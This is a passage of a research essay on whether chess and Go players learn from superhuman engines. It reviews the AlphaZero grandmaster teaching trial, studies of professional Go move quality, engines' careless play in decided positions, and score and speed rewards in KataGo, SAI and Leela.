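The four grandmasters were all current or former holders of world championship titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, by a chess blogger, identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published scores don't identify them.

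Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they chose a move in each position without help. In the second, they saw the same positions with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each grandmaster therefore saw 36 to 48 puzzles, a third of them repeats. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase, and did not tell the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

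| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. No two grandmasters studied the same set of concepts, so a difference between two players' scores could come from the players or from what they were taught.

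If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved by luck about one time in 16. Schut and colleagues instead measure the strength of the result across concepts, and report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose on 8 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, and the usual formula then gives a standard error of at least 0.3. At best, the average gain is more than twice the standard error, so there is some evidence of a real improvement, but much less than there would be if the published figure were right.

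The researchers call the trial a proof of concept and list several other explanations for the gains. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, some concepts may have been easier to teach, and a player may have overthought some of the answers. The grandmasters may also have learned to expect complicated, counterintuitive solutions in general. The researchers think top players are less prone to this priming because they look for unusual ideas anyway.

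A control group would have helped to show whether the concepts themselves caused the grandmasters' improvement. The researchers compared training on prototypes with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games when the students were networks, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. If other players had studied AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions and improved just as much on the same test, the concepts would account for little of the grandmasters' improvement.

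Priming could also pass on AlphaZero's priorities without its judgement. The researchers chose positions where even two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so an obvious move was probably wrong more often than in an ordinary game. A player who learned from the puzzles to distrust obvious moves might score well in the third phase and then reject good obvious moves in ordinary games.

### Did they lack the concept or miscalculate?

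The blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* expresses doubt that the grandmasters learned many concepts. Its example is the puzzle in which White's bishop provokes a pawn move and then retreats, an idea strong players know well. They may see the idea and still reject it because they miss one critical move several turns later, or because they find it hard to weigh against other ideas. In that case, AlphaZero would be better at calculation but would use the same concepts.

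This is a good explanation for the low scores in the first phase but a weaker one for the later rise, because a grandmaster's ability to calculate is unlikely to have improved much over a few dozen puzzles. The players may have calculated for longer or given unusual moves more attention, but that would be a form of priming.

The grandmasters' comments suggest that they found something new, at least in the combinations. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later advances and sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king to open lines. One grandmaster called the queen move useful but the plan to advance the pawn "not natural". The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward.

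Schut and colleagues had trouble saying what the concept was. They describe it as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach longer-term goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They also graphed how it relates to known concepts and found links to space and to recapturing pieces. They acknowledge that it may not be clear what the example positions have in common. If the researchers can't state the idea precisely, it is hard to check whether a grandmaster learned it or a similar one.

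### A concept that a grandmaster did not take up

The teaching did not always work. In one case, AlphaZero put space and active pieces before material and king safety, and the grandmaster did not do the same. These priorities would be the riskiest for a person to adopt, because a player who gives up material and exposes the king has to get the following moves right.

The score alone can't show why the grandmaster stayed with the usual priorities. The player may not have understood AlphaZero's idea, which would be a failure to learn, or may have understood it and judged it too dangerous to play, which could be good judgement. A test based on AlphaZero's moves counts both as wrong answers.

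The researchers conjecture that AlphaZero's disregard for time may also lead to concepts that people find hard to learn. In one of their prototypes, for example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row and begins to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan takes a long time and gives Black a chance to prepare, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

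AlphaZero plays slowly in this position because the faster attack would be worse. In a won game, it might play just as slowly for no reason. To apply the lesson correctly, a person has to know which kind of position is on the board. The method's rule against similar pairs may help, since it should remove many of the pointless slow lines and leave the necessary ones. However, puzzles that contain only necessary slow plans give the learner no practice in recognising when speed is better.

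### What the trial left untested

Schut and colleagues did not test whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards or still remembered the ideas months later. Agreeing more often with AlphaZero in selected puzzles could improve a player's results, but it could also leave them unchanged if such positions are rare or if the player can't play the resulting positions well.

The trial also doesn't show whether this kind of teaching could convey a neglected concept, because the filters had removed such concepts before the grandmasters saw any puzzles. There was no puzzle where the right answer was the quickest win, or the safest move for someone short of time. The grandmasters may have kept all their existing knowledge of these things, but nobody checked.

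No one appears to have replicated the trial. The researchers could not share AlphaZero's code or the games they used because these are proprietary, and they withheld the individual answers to protect the players' privacy. They published all the puzzles, so another group could repeat the human part with more players and a control group. To repeat the extraction, researchers would need an open program such as Leela Chess Zero. Lomasov and colleagues point out that the original study covered only standard chess, so researchers could also try positions from outside it.

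### Do newer methods have the same blind spot?

Newer methods depend less on contrasting the lines an agent prefers with those it rejects, but most still leave out won positions or measure success by an engine's judgement.

Lin and colleagues broke the activity of Leela's network into features without using information about which moves were good. They trained the method on 800 million board squares from ordinary online games. The results could in principle include a feature for a neglected concept, if the network encodes it. But to explain a particular move, they kept only the features that significantly influenced that move's probability. This step drops any idea that the network encodes but doesn't use.

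One of their examples shows the network neglecting a very basic idea. White can give checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a pawn capture that gives check. The researchers traced the low probability to features that exaggerated the need to defend. Someone who used these features to learn why the network rated the pawn capture higher would be studying an error. This error is easy to catch because it involves a checkmate in one, but most chess ideas are harder to verify.

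In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) use BinProp, a method that doesn't draw on the network's activity. A language model writes short programs that each test a position for one feature, called a motif. BinProp runs each program on 100,000 positions where the player to move is ahead and 100,000 where that player is behind, according to Stockfish. It keeps a motif if it is more common in the first group by over one percentage point and doesn't overlap too much with a stronger motif. For example, the player to move was ahead in material in 61.5 per cent of the better positions and 5.5 per cent of the worse ones.

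BinProp has no novelty filter, so it can return ideas that people already know. Most of the language models tested produced a motif for having two bishops when the opponent has fewer, even though probes showed that the related concept of imbalance had faded from AlphaZero's later layers. Evidently, an idea that is hard to read from a network can still be recovered by checking it against many evaluated positions.

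But BinProp also excludes positions with an overwhelming lead, where indifference is most common. Its better positions are ahead by only 1.25 to 2.5 pawns. When Press and Golubev tested explanations of individual moves, they left out forced checkmates and positions with an overwhelming advantage, where they considered the explanation often trivial. It may be trivial to a master, but probably not to a beginner who is a rook ahead and doesn't know how to win.

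Each motif's score depended on whether it still separated good positions from bad ones on boards that the language model had not seen. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the average score rose from 3.1 per cent for direct questioning to 29.6 per cent for BinProp. Fifteen titled players compared the explanations and chose BinProp's in 59.9 per cent of 232 responses. The 95 per cent interval, 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, includes 50 per cent, so the players may have had no preference. They judged which explanation was better but did not have to use either one in play.

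*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) comes closer to measuring what people need. The researchers gave 30 university students puzzles from a children's chess book. The students solved some puzzles without help, some with the book's explanation and some with a language model's description of Stockfish's plan. Stockfish evaluated the final position, and the researchers converted its evaluation into a chance of winning. A student could therefore earn full credit for a different move from Stockfish's if it led to an equally good position.

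The researchers tested the descriptions in two ways. In one, the opponent always played the reply Stockfish rated best. In the other, they tried three replies and continued with the one the student handled worst.

| Help given | Best reply only | Worst of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Book's explanation | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| Description of Stockfish's plan | 0.604 | 0.513 |
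| Best possible score | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of help worked. Students did slightly better with the description of Stockfish's plan when the opponent played as Stockfish expected, and slightly better with the book when the opponent could choose an awkward reply. Chance could explain both differences, since they are only 0.031 and 0.018, and students' scores typically differed from the average by about 0.13. If the differences are real, the reason may be that a human author thinks more about what can go wrong for a learner. The students had the description in front of them while they played, so the results show that they could follow it, but not that they learned anything lasting.

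The same study is a reason for caution about using machines as stand-ins for human students. Brinkmann and colleagues consider it promising to select concepts by whether one AI system can teach them to another, as the chess trial did. Yet in the harder of the two tests, OpenAI's o3 model gained more from the language model's descriptions than from the book, while the students gained slightly more from the book. An earlier copy of AlphaZero is even less like a human student. It has the same kind of network and search as its teacher and has only ever trained to win, so its training favors quick or simple wins no more than AlphaZero's does.

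## What have players learned from superhuman engines, and where have they learned least?

Professional Go players have made better moves since superhuman engines (game-playing programs) appeared, and the clearest gains are in the opening. We would expect this if people don't learn the concepts an engine neglects, because programs trained only to win play most carelessly late in the game, when the result is often settled. But openings are also easier to study, and most of the research scores moves by an engine's win probability, which barely changes when a player wastes a move in a won game. None of these studies measured whether players adopt an engine's careless play.

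### Better openings in Go

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's own choice. If KataGo's move gave a 55 per cent chance and the player's gave 52, the player's move scored 97 out of 100. Average scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

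After 2016, players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. For each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence that had not appeared in any earlier game in the database. Before 2016, these novel moves had been coming later and later, since every new game adds to the stock of known sequences.

The novel moves also got better. Before superhuman AI, they scored about 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves at the same stage. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap.

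Memorising engine moves can't explain all of this improvement. About 40 per cent of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 per cent improved too, as did replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendation. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence new to the database, yet the improvement continued up to about move 50.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used the engine Leela Zero to score 749,190 moves from 24,973 professional games played between 2015 and 2019. That is 30 moves per game, so their main results also concern the opening. Before the first superhuman program became publicly available in February 2017, the average move lowered a player's win probability by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's best move. Afterwards the loss was about 0.76 points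 smaller, a reduction of roughly 30 per cent.

Nobody recorded how much each professional used engines, so Choi and colleagues compared groups whose use probably differed. Players below the median age improved more than older players, and players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was lower. The release of an older and much weaker program, Crazy Stone, in 2015 brought no improvement. Superhuman engines therefore probably caused much of the gain, although younger players may have differed from older ones in other ways.

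It is less clear how much the openings themselves changed. Professionals departed from known sequences earlier, but *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) describes the disruption as modest and short-lived compared with four centuries of recorded games. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied professional matches from 2003 to 2021 and concluded that AI had advanced players' knowledge while reducing its diversity. However, the variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before superhuman AI. If players do converge on what the engines recommend, fewer of them will be left to teach ideas that the engines neglect.

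### Learning from a win probability

Watching AlphaGo's games seems to have taught professionals little. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) divided 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals into three periods: before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the 19 months when players could see only AlphaGo's moves, and the time after October 2017, when they could run open-source programs themselves. They found a meaningful improvement only in the third period. By then, players could enter any position into a program, see how it would answer each reply, and read its estimate of who was winning.

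Shin Jinseo, the South Korean player ranked first in the world in 2020, described this way of studying in two interviews that Choi and colleagues quote. Shin had trained with an engine since 2017, using it to check its suggested moves and predict opponents' early moves. Before engines, players replayed their games together and argued about which moves were mistakes. Shin said that this had become "almost meaningless", because the engine now shows the win probability after every move. A drop from 60 to 40 per cent is an error, and one from 80 to 20 is a critical mistake.

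This method should be very good at exposing mistakes that lose games, but it also teaches players to disregard points that don't affect who wins, as the engine does. A player who gives away a point from a comfortable lead loses almost no win probability, so the move isn't a mistake by Shin's standard. To notice the lost point, the player would also need a score estimate, which some engines, such as KataGo, provide.

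That isn't evidence that Shin or anyone else became careless. Professionals learned to count endgames long before engines existed, and they can tell when a move wastes a point. A student who learned mainly from win probabilities would be less protected against becoming careless.

### Smaller gains later in the game

Choi and colleagues extended their comparison of younger and older players beyond the opening, 30 moves at a time. The younger players improved more than the older players by an average of 0.203 percentage points per move over the first 30 moves, but by only 0.050 over the first 180.

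These averages overlap, and the difference in the later moves looks even smaller when they are separated out. If every game lasted at least 180 moves, the total difference would be 180 × 0.050, or 9.0 points. The first 30 moves would account for 30 × 0.203, or about 6.1 points, leaving 2.9 points for the other 150 moves. That is about 0.02 per move, a tenth of the figure for the opening.

The comparison can't show how much everyone's late-game play improved, because the older players were learning too. It also misses the end of many games. The median game in the Korean data had 212 moves, so the last 30 or so, where endgame technique matters most, fall outside the range.

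*PGD* (Gao, 2022) found a similar pattern in 98,043 professional games. After 2016, players' agreement with KataGo's preferred moves rose steeply in the first 50 moves and much less in later moves. Gao's explanation is that later moves are harder to imitate.

There are at least four ways to explain the smaller gains:

- The engines teach endgames badly because they don't care about points they can spare.
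- Openings recur from game to game, so a player can prepare them at home and use what was learned many times.
- Professionals already played endgames well and had little left to learn.
- A win probability fails to register much of what players gain or lose once one side is far ahead.

Recurrence clearly affects what players learn, since every game starts from an empty board and the first few moves come from a small set, whereas two endgames are almost never the same. Choi and colleagues add that players relied heavily on convention early in the game, when they have the most possible moves and are least able to work out where they lead. An engine could correct those conventions. Neither explanation depends on careless play by the engine. Even a perfect teacher of endgames would face the same difficulty, although it could still teach general skills such as counting.

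Whether professionals already played endgames well depends on how you measure it. In the Korean data, the gap between human and engine moves was small at the start, grew through the middle of the game and shrank towards the end. Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that it shrank because there were fewer moves left to choose from. Many games are also decided by then, so the measure could account for some of the apparent skill.

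Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured errors in points instead. They used KataGo to analyse 200 professional games played since 2016 and 200 computer tournament games between programs ranging from amateur to superhuman strength. They counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points compared with KataGo's best choice.

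| Positions counted | Professionals | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.0% errors | 21.0% errors |
| Still contested | 4.4% errors | 2.1% errors |

The programs look far worse than the professionals unless the analysis is limited to contested positions, where each side has at least a 10 per cent chance of winning. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the difference to two habits. Programs far ahead play slack moves, and programs hopelessly behind play on with desperate invasions, while a professional would usually resign. The researchers don't report how many errors came from each habit. They think slack moves simplify the position and remove risk, which is the more charitable of the two views Go players took of AlphaGo's endings. We can't tell from a count of lost points whether a particular concession made the win any safer.

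The programs' mistakes are fairly worrying for anyone learning from these games. More than one in five of their moves lost at least three points, and late in the game more than one in four did.

In contested games, professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but 5 to 10 per cent of their moves in the middle of the game were errors, rising to nearly 15 per cent around moves 170 to 190. Fatigue, time pressure and complicated positions could all contribute to the higher rate late in the game, and so could the selection of games, since those still contested at that point may be unusually difficult. Even so, professionals seem to have plenty of room to improve in close endgames.

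All the professional games in this error analysis were played after 2016, so the analysis can't show whether endgame play has improved or worsened since players began studying with engines. Gao reports that the average number of points lost per move fell quickly after AlphaGo. This is evidence against a large increase in carelessness, though better openings could hide a small decline in endgame play.

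One result from Choi and colleagues is weak evidence that players improved their play after the opening. Younger players' chance of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points relative to older players', and better play in the first 30 moves explained only about a fifth of the increase. The rest might have come from better later moves, or from something unrelated to engines, such as the younger players gaining experience.

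### How to look for copied carelessness

Existing game records could provide a much better test. A researcher could take endgames from before and after 2016, measure the points lost per move, and sort the positions by the size of the lead. If players had copied the engines, they should now lose more points than before when they are comfortably ahead, but not when the game is close. If endgames are just hard to learn, there would be no reason to expect the change to depend on the lead.

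The researcher would have to keep the moves played after the winner is almost determined, which other studies remove, because carelessness would appear there. Gao excludes them as "garbage moves" when calculating the features used to predict results, and Cerioli and colleagues discard everything after either side's chance of winning first exceeds 90 per cent. Both choices make sense for studying serious mistakes.

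Some concessions would still be sensible, so the test would need to compare players who relied on engines to different degrees, perhaps by age or country, as Choi and colleagues did for openings.

### Have professionals stopped simplifying?

Keeping the position simple is another human habit that AlphaZero has little use for, and there is better evidence about this one. Cerioli and colleagues measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a Go board depend on one another. They used KataGo to predict who would end up owning each point, added a stone at random and recorded how the predictions changed. Two groups of stones, or a group and a disputed area, are strongly linked if they are close together and the extra stone tends to change the predictions for both.

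The researchers put the strengths of all the links in a matrix and call its largest eigenvalue strategic tension. It grows when many parts of the board are linked. Two groups joined by a link of strength 2 have a tension of 2, and three groups, each joined to the other two by links of strength 2, have a tension of 4. When tension is high, a player can't settle one area without affecting others.

Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed above its old level. Professionals' games now have nearly the same tension as those of the engine Leela Zero. General improvement is unlikely to explain the rise, because stronger amateurs play with less tension than weaker ones.

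Cerioli and colleagues see this as a success, with AI helping players to stop simplifying too early. That may be right, since Shin and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both found that professionals' moves improved over the same period. But we would also expect this pattern if players had adopted an engine's priorities without its ability to calculate. Professionals' error rates rise through the middle of the game as fights accumulate, while the engines' error rates stay low. Cerioli and colleagues accept that people find this complexity harder to handle.

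Choosing between these readings requires knowing whether professionals now lose more games from winning positions because they kept things complicated, which nobody has reported. AI also probably doesn't deserve all the credit or all the blame for the rise, which began about eight years before AlphaGo's victory. At that time, Go programs were still much weaker than professionals and, judging by the later test of Crazy Stone, probably had little to teach them.

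### What chess players missed

The evidence closest to this concern comes from older, weaker machines. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied more than 20,000 chess players and 500,000 tournament games from the period when chess computers first became available. Players in Western Europe could buy them from 1977, but Soviet players could not until 1989, so the researchers could compare players with and without access. The computers helped people improve by substituting for scarce human training partners. According to Choi and colleagues, only players who were weaker than the machines benefited.

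But Gaessler and Piezunka also found that the computers were an imperfect substitute for human opponents. The computers didn't make the kinds of mistakes people make, so players who trained with them didn't learn to exploit those mistakes.

Here the learners failed to acquire a useful skill that was missing from the teacher's play, which is the third step of the concern. But the cause was that early chess computers made different mistakes from people, not that they were trained only to win against themselves. Still, a modern engine gives a player even less practice at punishing ordinary human errors, and its training doesn't reward aiming for them.

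Elite players seem to have noticed the problem and worked around it. In a TechSpot article, the chess author Peter Doggers describes players who have stopped looking for a clear advantage from the opening. Instead, they try to surprise their opponents with a strange-looking move that the engine rates as equal and the opponent probably hasn't studied. In the 2024 Candidates tournament, Hikaru Nakamura chose a theoretically weaker but less studied line and drew. These players check with the engine that a move is safe, but they rely on their own knowledge of people to judge whether it will be hard to answer.

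Less experienced players may find that second step difficult. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people, because keeping an advantage can require a precise sequence of best moves. An evaluation that favors White depends on White finding those moves.

Recent research on chess results reveals little about which skills players gained. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) studied a rise in draws in slow, over-the-board chess that coincided with the spread of free neural-network engines around 2020. After the pandemic, players got results previously expected of higher-rated players, and the difference was larger for lower-rated players. This is consistent with widespread learning from engines. But they did not observe who used an engine,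 and they can't separate its effect from other changes in how people prepared or played during the pandemic.

González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta asked more specifically whether AlphaZero gave people new ideas. They treat AlphaZero's arrival as a natural experiment and describe their results as the first causal evidence that AI of this kind affects the production of ideas, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022). Like most of this research, their study was designed to detect what people gained, so it might not reveal ideas they had stopped using.

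### Learning from a teacher that never wastes a move

In simple chess endings, players can avoid an engine's neglect of speed by using tablebases, which are stored solutions. A tablebase that records the distance to checkmate always gives the fastest win. *Beyond checkmate* (2025) found that chess programs choose the best move more often in the endgame than in the middle of the game, while people do about equally well in both. It attributes the programs' endgame strength to these stored solutions. If people learned endings easily from tablebases, engines' neglect of some concepts would be a more likely reason for the small gains in Go.

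The best-known attempts suggest that learning from superhuman play isn't easy. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built a database for the ending of queen against rook, which chess players regarded as a fairly routine win. By the usual account, the American grandmaster Walter Browne played the side with the queen against Thompson's database, in a position where perfect play wins in 31 moves, and failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow. Browne then studied the ending, tried again from another position of the same difficulty, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

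John Roycroft, a British authority on composed endgames, took on a harder case in the 1980s, two bishops against a knight. Chess players had long believed that the side with the knight could draw from a certain defensive position, but Thompson's database showed that the bishops win, sometimes only after more than 60 moves. Roycroft studied the ending at length with the database's help but reportedly never fully mastered it. The AI researchers Donald Michie and Ivan Bratko discussed his attempt.

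Both men were already experts and had access to perfect play, so concepts neglected by the teacher can't have held them back. A tablebase gives the right move without a reason, so the learner has to find a rule that connects thousands of right moves. In two bishops against a knight, there may be no rule simple enough for a person to remember.

These were two people working on unusually hard endings, and Browne did improve. Most players need much simpler skills, such as winning quickly with a queen against a lone king, which beginners learn from a good rule in books. An experiment could use that ending to separate the two obstacles. One group of beginners would study wins from a tablebase, and another would study wins from an AlphaZero-style program that isn't rewarded for winning faster. If the tablebase group then gave checkmate in fewer moves, the lack of that reward would have hindered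 the other group's learning. If both groups were equally slow, the main difficulty would be learning from examples without an explanation.

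## Can an agent be trained or questioned so that it teaches what people need?

Developers have made game programs less wasteful by rewarding wide margins or short wins. Others have trained programs to predict what people at a given level would play, which could help a tutor decide what to teach. These methods should help with some neglected concepts, but almost nobody has tested them on learners. Rewarding margin or speed also doesn't help with concepts that nobody thought to reward.

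### Rewarding points in KataGo

In the 2017 forum thread about AlphaGo's endgames, Spight suggested that a program trained for endgame play in general could be a good tutor for people. David Wu, who later created KataGo, replied under the name lightvector that programmers had got much stronger play by maximising the chance of winning than by maximising the expected margin.

KataGo still puts winning first, but adds a smaller reward for points. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains that this makes the program more useful for analysing people's games and for playing with a handicap. If x is the final margin, the search tries to maximise the expected value of

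u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first part is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second part, x₀ is the margin the network predicts when the search begins, b is the width of the board, and c sets how much points matter. Wu started c at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training.

Suppose KataGo's expected result on a full-sized board, where b is 19, is a ten-point win, and it finds a line that wins by eleven. With c at 0.4, the extra point adds about 0.013. A win and a loss differ by 2, so the extra point is worth the same as a 0.67 percentage point increase in the chance of winning. In the earlier example, where a player's lead fell from ten points to nine, the chance of winning changed by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

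The arctan function flattens out, so forty extra points are worth about 14 percentage points of winning chance, not 27. The program therefore gains little by gambling on a huge win. The second part stays between −0.4 and 0.4, so the narrowest win is always worth more than the narrowest loss.

In a separate change, Wu trained the network to predict the final margin and who will own each point on the board, as well as the winner. If a player loses because of a mistake in one corner, the network can locate the mistake from the ownership of that corner, but not from the result alone. Wu found that these extra predictions made training noticeably more efficient. They help the network encode information about points, while the reward leads the search to act on it.

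Players seem to like the result. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz that KataGo is "no longer slack" and that its estimate of the score made it more useful for learning than earlier programs. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* credits the score reward for KataGo's popularity in handicap games, where it has to find good moves when it is far behind. Professionals have improved since programs like KataGo became available, but no known study separates the effect of the score estimate from that of the win probability.

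### What KataGo still gets wrong

The score reward penalises wasted points, but it doesn't always favour the move a person should learn. In one set of 125 endgame positions, Husna and Müller found that KataGo with a small search chose a move that was optimal for the whole board 98 per cent of the time, but chose the move with the best incentive, the one that gained most in its own area, only 85 per cent of the time. A move can be second best locally and still lead to the same final score, because of what is left to play elsewhere. The score reward then doesn't penalise that move, but a student who learns the same habit could lose a point in another game.

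KataGo also trains less on games that are nearly decided. Once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has been below 5 per cent for five turns, the program searches less and records fewer positions for training. When that chance is 1 per cent, it records about 28 per cent of the positions it otherwise would. This saves computing time, but AlphaZero-style programs play most carelessly in these positions.

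Simplifying is a bigger problem, because the score reward can discourage it. In 2026 Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and won two of them. He won the third game by 11.5 points. Morse told Lantz that Shin had deliberately given up most of the other seven points of the handicap, a little at a time, to make the rest of the game simpler. By KataGo's estimate of the score, each of those concessions was a small mistake. A student who tried to avoid every lost point would learn not to simplify in this way.

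### A winning chance for every handicap in SAI

Morandin and colleagues trained SAI to estimate its chance of winning with any number of bonus or penalty points. They sometimes restarted a self-play game from the middle and changed komi to make the position even. The network therefore trained on many close games, including some that began from positions where one side had been far ahead.

SAI can then play as if its lead were smaller than it is. In one setting, it averages its winning chance over all handicaps between the real one and the one that would make the game even. A wasted point lowers this average even if it barely changes the winning chance at the real score.

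The researchers tested this setting on a nine-by-nine board by having three strong networks each play an ordinary copy of itself. They also tried using the setting only when the program estimated its chance of winning at above 70 per cent.

| When SAI plays for points | Wins as Black | Wins as White | Winning margin as Black | Winning margin as White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 69.2% | 11.1 | 8.9 |
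| Always | 11.5% | 57.3% | 10.7 | 13.6 |
| Only when likely to win | 32.0% | 64.3% | 14.5 | 15.3 |

Playing for points all the time weakened the program, especially as Black, when it was usually behind. The setting makes a losing position look better than it is, so the program may not take the risks it needs to. Playing for points only when ahead produced larger margins with little or no loss of strength. The results varied a lot between the three networks, so the small differences in win rate may not mean much.

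Morandin and colleagues also compared SAI's play with that of Leela Zero, a Go program that maximises only its chance of winning. Two strong amateurs judged 20 wins by each program against the same weaker opponent, without knowing which program had played. They found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's games and 11 of Leela Zero's. SAI's average margin was 16.0 points, and Leela Zero's was 6.3. But SAI had won only 194 of the 200 games from which the researchers drew its sample, while Leela Zero had won all 200 of its games. The programs also used different networks, so the setting may not account for the whole difference.

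The researchers hoped that programs like SAI would let people learn "an optimal game ending", and they proposed using it for teaching, but they did not test whether anyone learned from it. When SAI played strong human players, the researchers used its ordinary setting because they wanted it to win, and it again made some suboptimal moves.

### Rewarding a quick win

Chess and Hex have no score to maximise, but a developer can reward an agent for winning quickly. The simplest way is to discount the result, so that a win is worth less the longer it takes.

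In the earlier example of a search choosing between two winning moves, move B won at once and received 18 of the 64 visits. Move A won a turn later and received 46, because the policy favoured it. Now suppose that a win loses a tenth of its value with each single move of delay, counting both players' moves. A's win comes two moves later, so its value falls from 0.98 to 0.98 × 0.9², or about 0.79. The search then visits A 23 times and B 41 times, at which point their scores are again almost equal:

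- A: 0.79 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 8 / 24 ≈ 1.04
- B: 1.00 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 8 / 42 ≈ 1.05

Since the policy learns to copy the visits, it would soon come to prefer B. A milder discount has less effect:

| Value lost per move of delay | Visits to A | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 18 |
| 1% | 44 | 20 |
| 5% | 33 | 31 |
| 10% | 23 | 41 |

Discounting may make the program prefer a risky quick win to a safe slow one. With a 10 per cent discount per move, a certain win ten moves away is worth only 0.35. A gamble that wins immediately 70 per cent of the time and otherwise loses is worth 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, so the program would gamble. With a 1 per cent discount, the certain win is worth 0.90, and the program would gamble only if the gamble succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

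A steep discount also makes distant wins hard to distinguish from draws. In chess, where a draw is worth 0, a certain win 50 moves away is worth about 0.005 with a 10 per cent discount and 0.61 with a 1 per cent discount. If the discount applies to losses too, the losing side gains by delaying the end, which could encourage a different kind of pointless move.

No known study has measured how much strength an AlphaZero-style agent loses through discounting. SAI's results suggest that it would be safer to reward speed only when the program is already winning, and the chess program Leela does something like this. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a third network output, which predicts how many moves are left in the game. The developers hoped it would help the search take shorter routes to a win and reduce "shuffling", moving pieces back and forth without making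 progress. They also suggested showing the prediction to people, who might find it useful.

According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the search considers shorter wins only when a position's value is above 0.80, and the bonus for a shorter win is at most 0.03 by default. That is enough to separate nearly equal moves but too little to justify much risk. If move B in the two-move example received the full bonus, it would get 22 visits instead of 18, but it would catch up with A after about 400 visits rather than about 2,500.

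A chess forum user wrote in *The new MLH settings* that Leela often let won endings slip away because every move looked winning, but that with this feature it "goes for the kill". The user recommends a maximum bonus of 0.15, five times the default. This is one person's impression, and a controlled comparison of game lengths would be better evidence.

A reward for speed could also reduce the wasted moves in Hex without anyone defining a dead cell, because filling one usually delays the win. But it wouldn't teach a player to recognise dead cells while the game is still open, or to prefer a longer win that is easier to play. Rewards for speed and margin mostly help when the agent neglects a concept because it doesn't affect the result, and do little when the agent's search replaces the concept.

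### Asking an unchanged agent better questions

Retraining isn't always necessary. If an agent ignores a concept only because the game is already won, a teacher can give it a position where the concept decides the game.

The forced tests in Hex did this for bridges. In a similar position with a dead cell, the student would see the agent's value estimate drop sharply if Black filled that cell. In chess, a teacher could set up a winning ending with only ten moves left before the fifty-move rule allows a draw. A slow plan would only draw, so the agent's preferred line should show how to make progress quickly. The teacher would still need a tablebase to check that line, because the agent might not know how to win in time.

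In Go, the teacher can change komi. Suppose White is ahead by ten points and the teacher lowers komi by 9.5 points. White now leads by half a point and would lose the game by giving up a single point, so the agent has a strong reason to find the best endgame move.

Older Go programs did this automatically. A mailing-list discussion of *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* describes "dynamic komi", which adjusts the score whenever the estimated chance of winning leaves a range such as 40 to 60 per cent. According to the same discussion, users can set KataGo's komi themselves. KataGo should cope with unusual values because Wu varied komi during training, occasionally to extremes.

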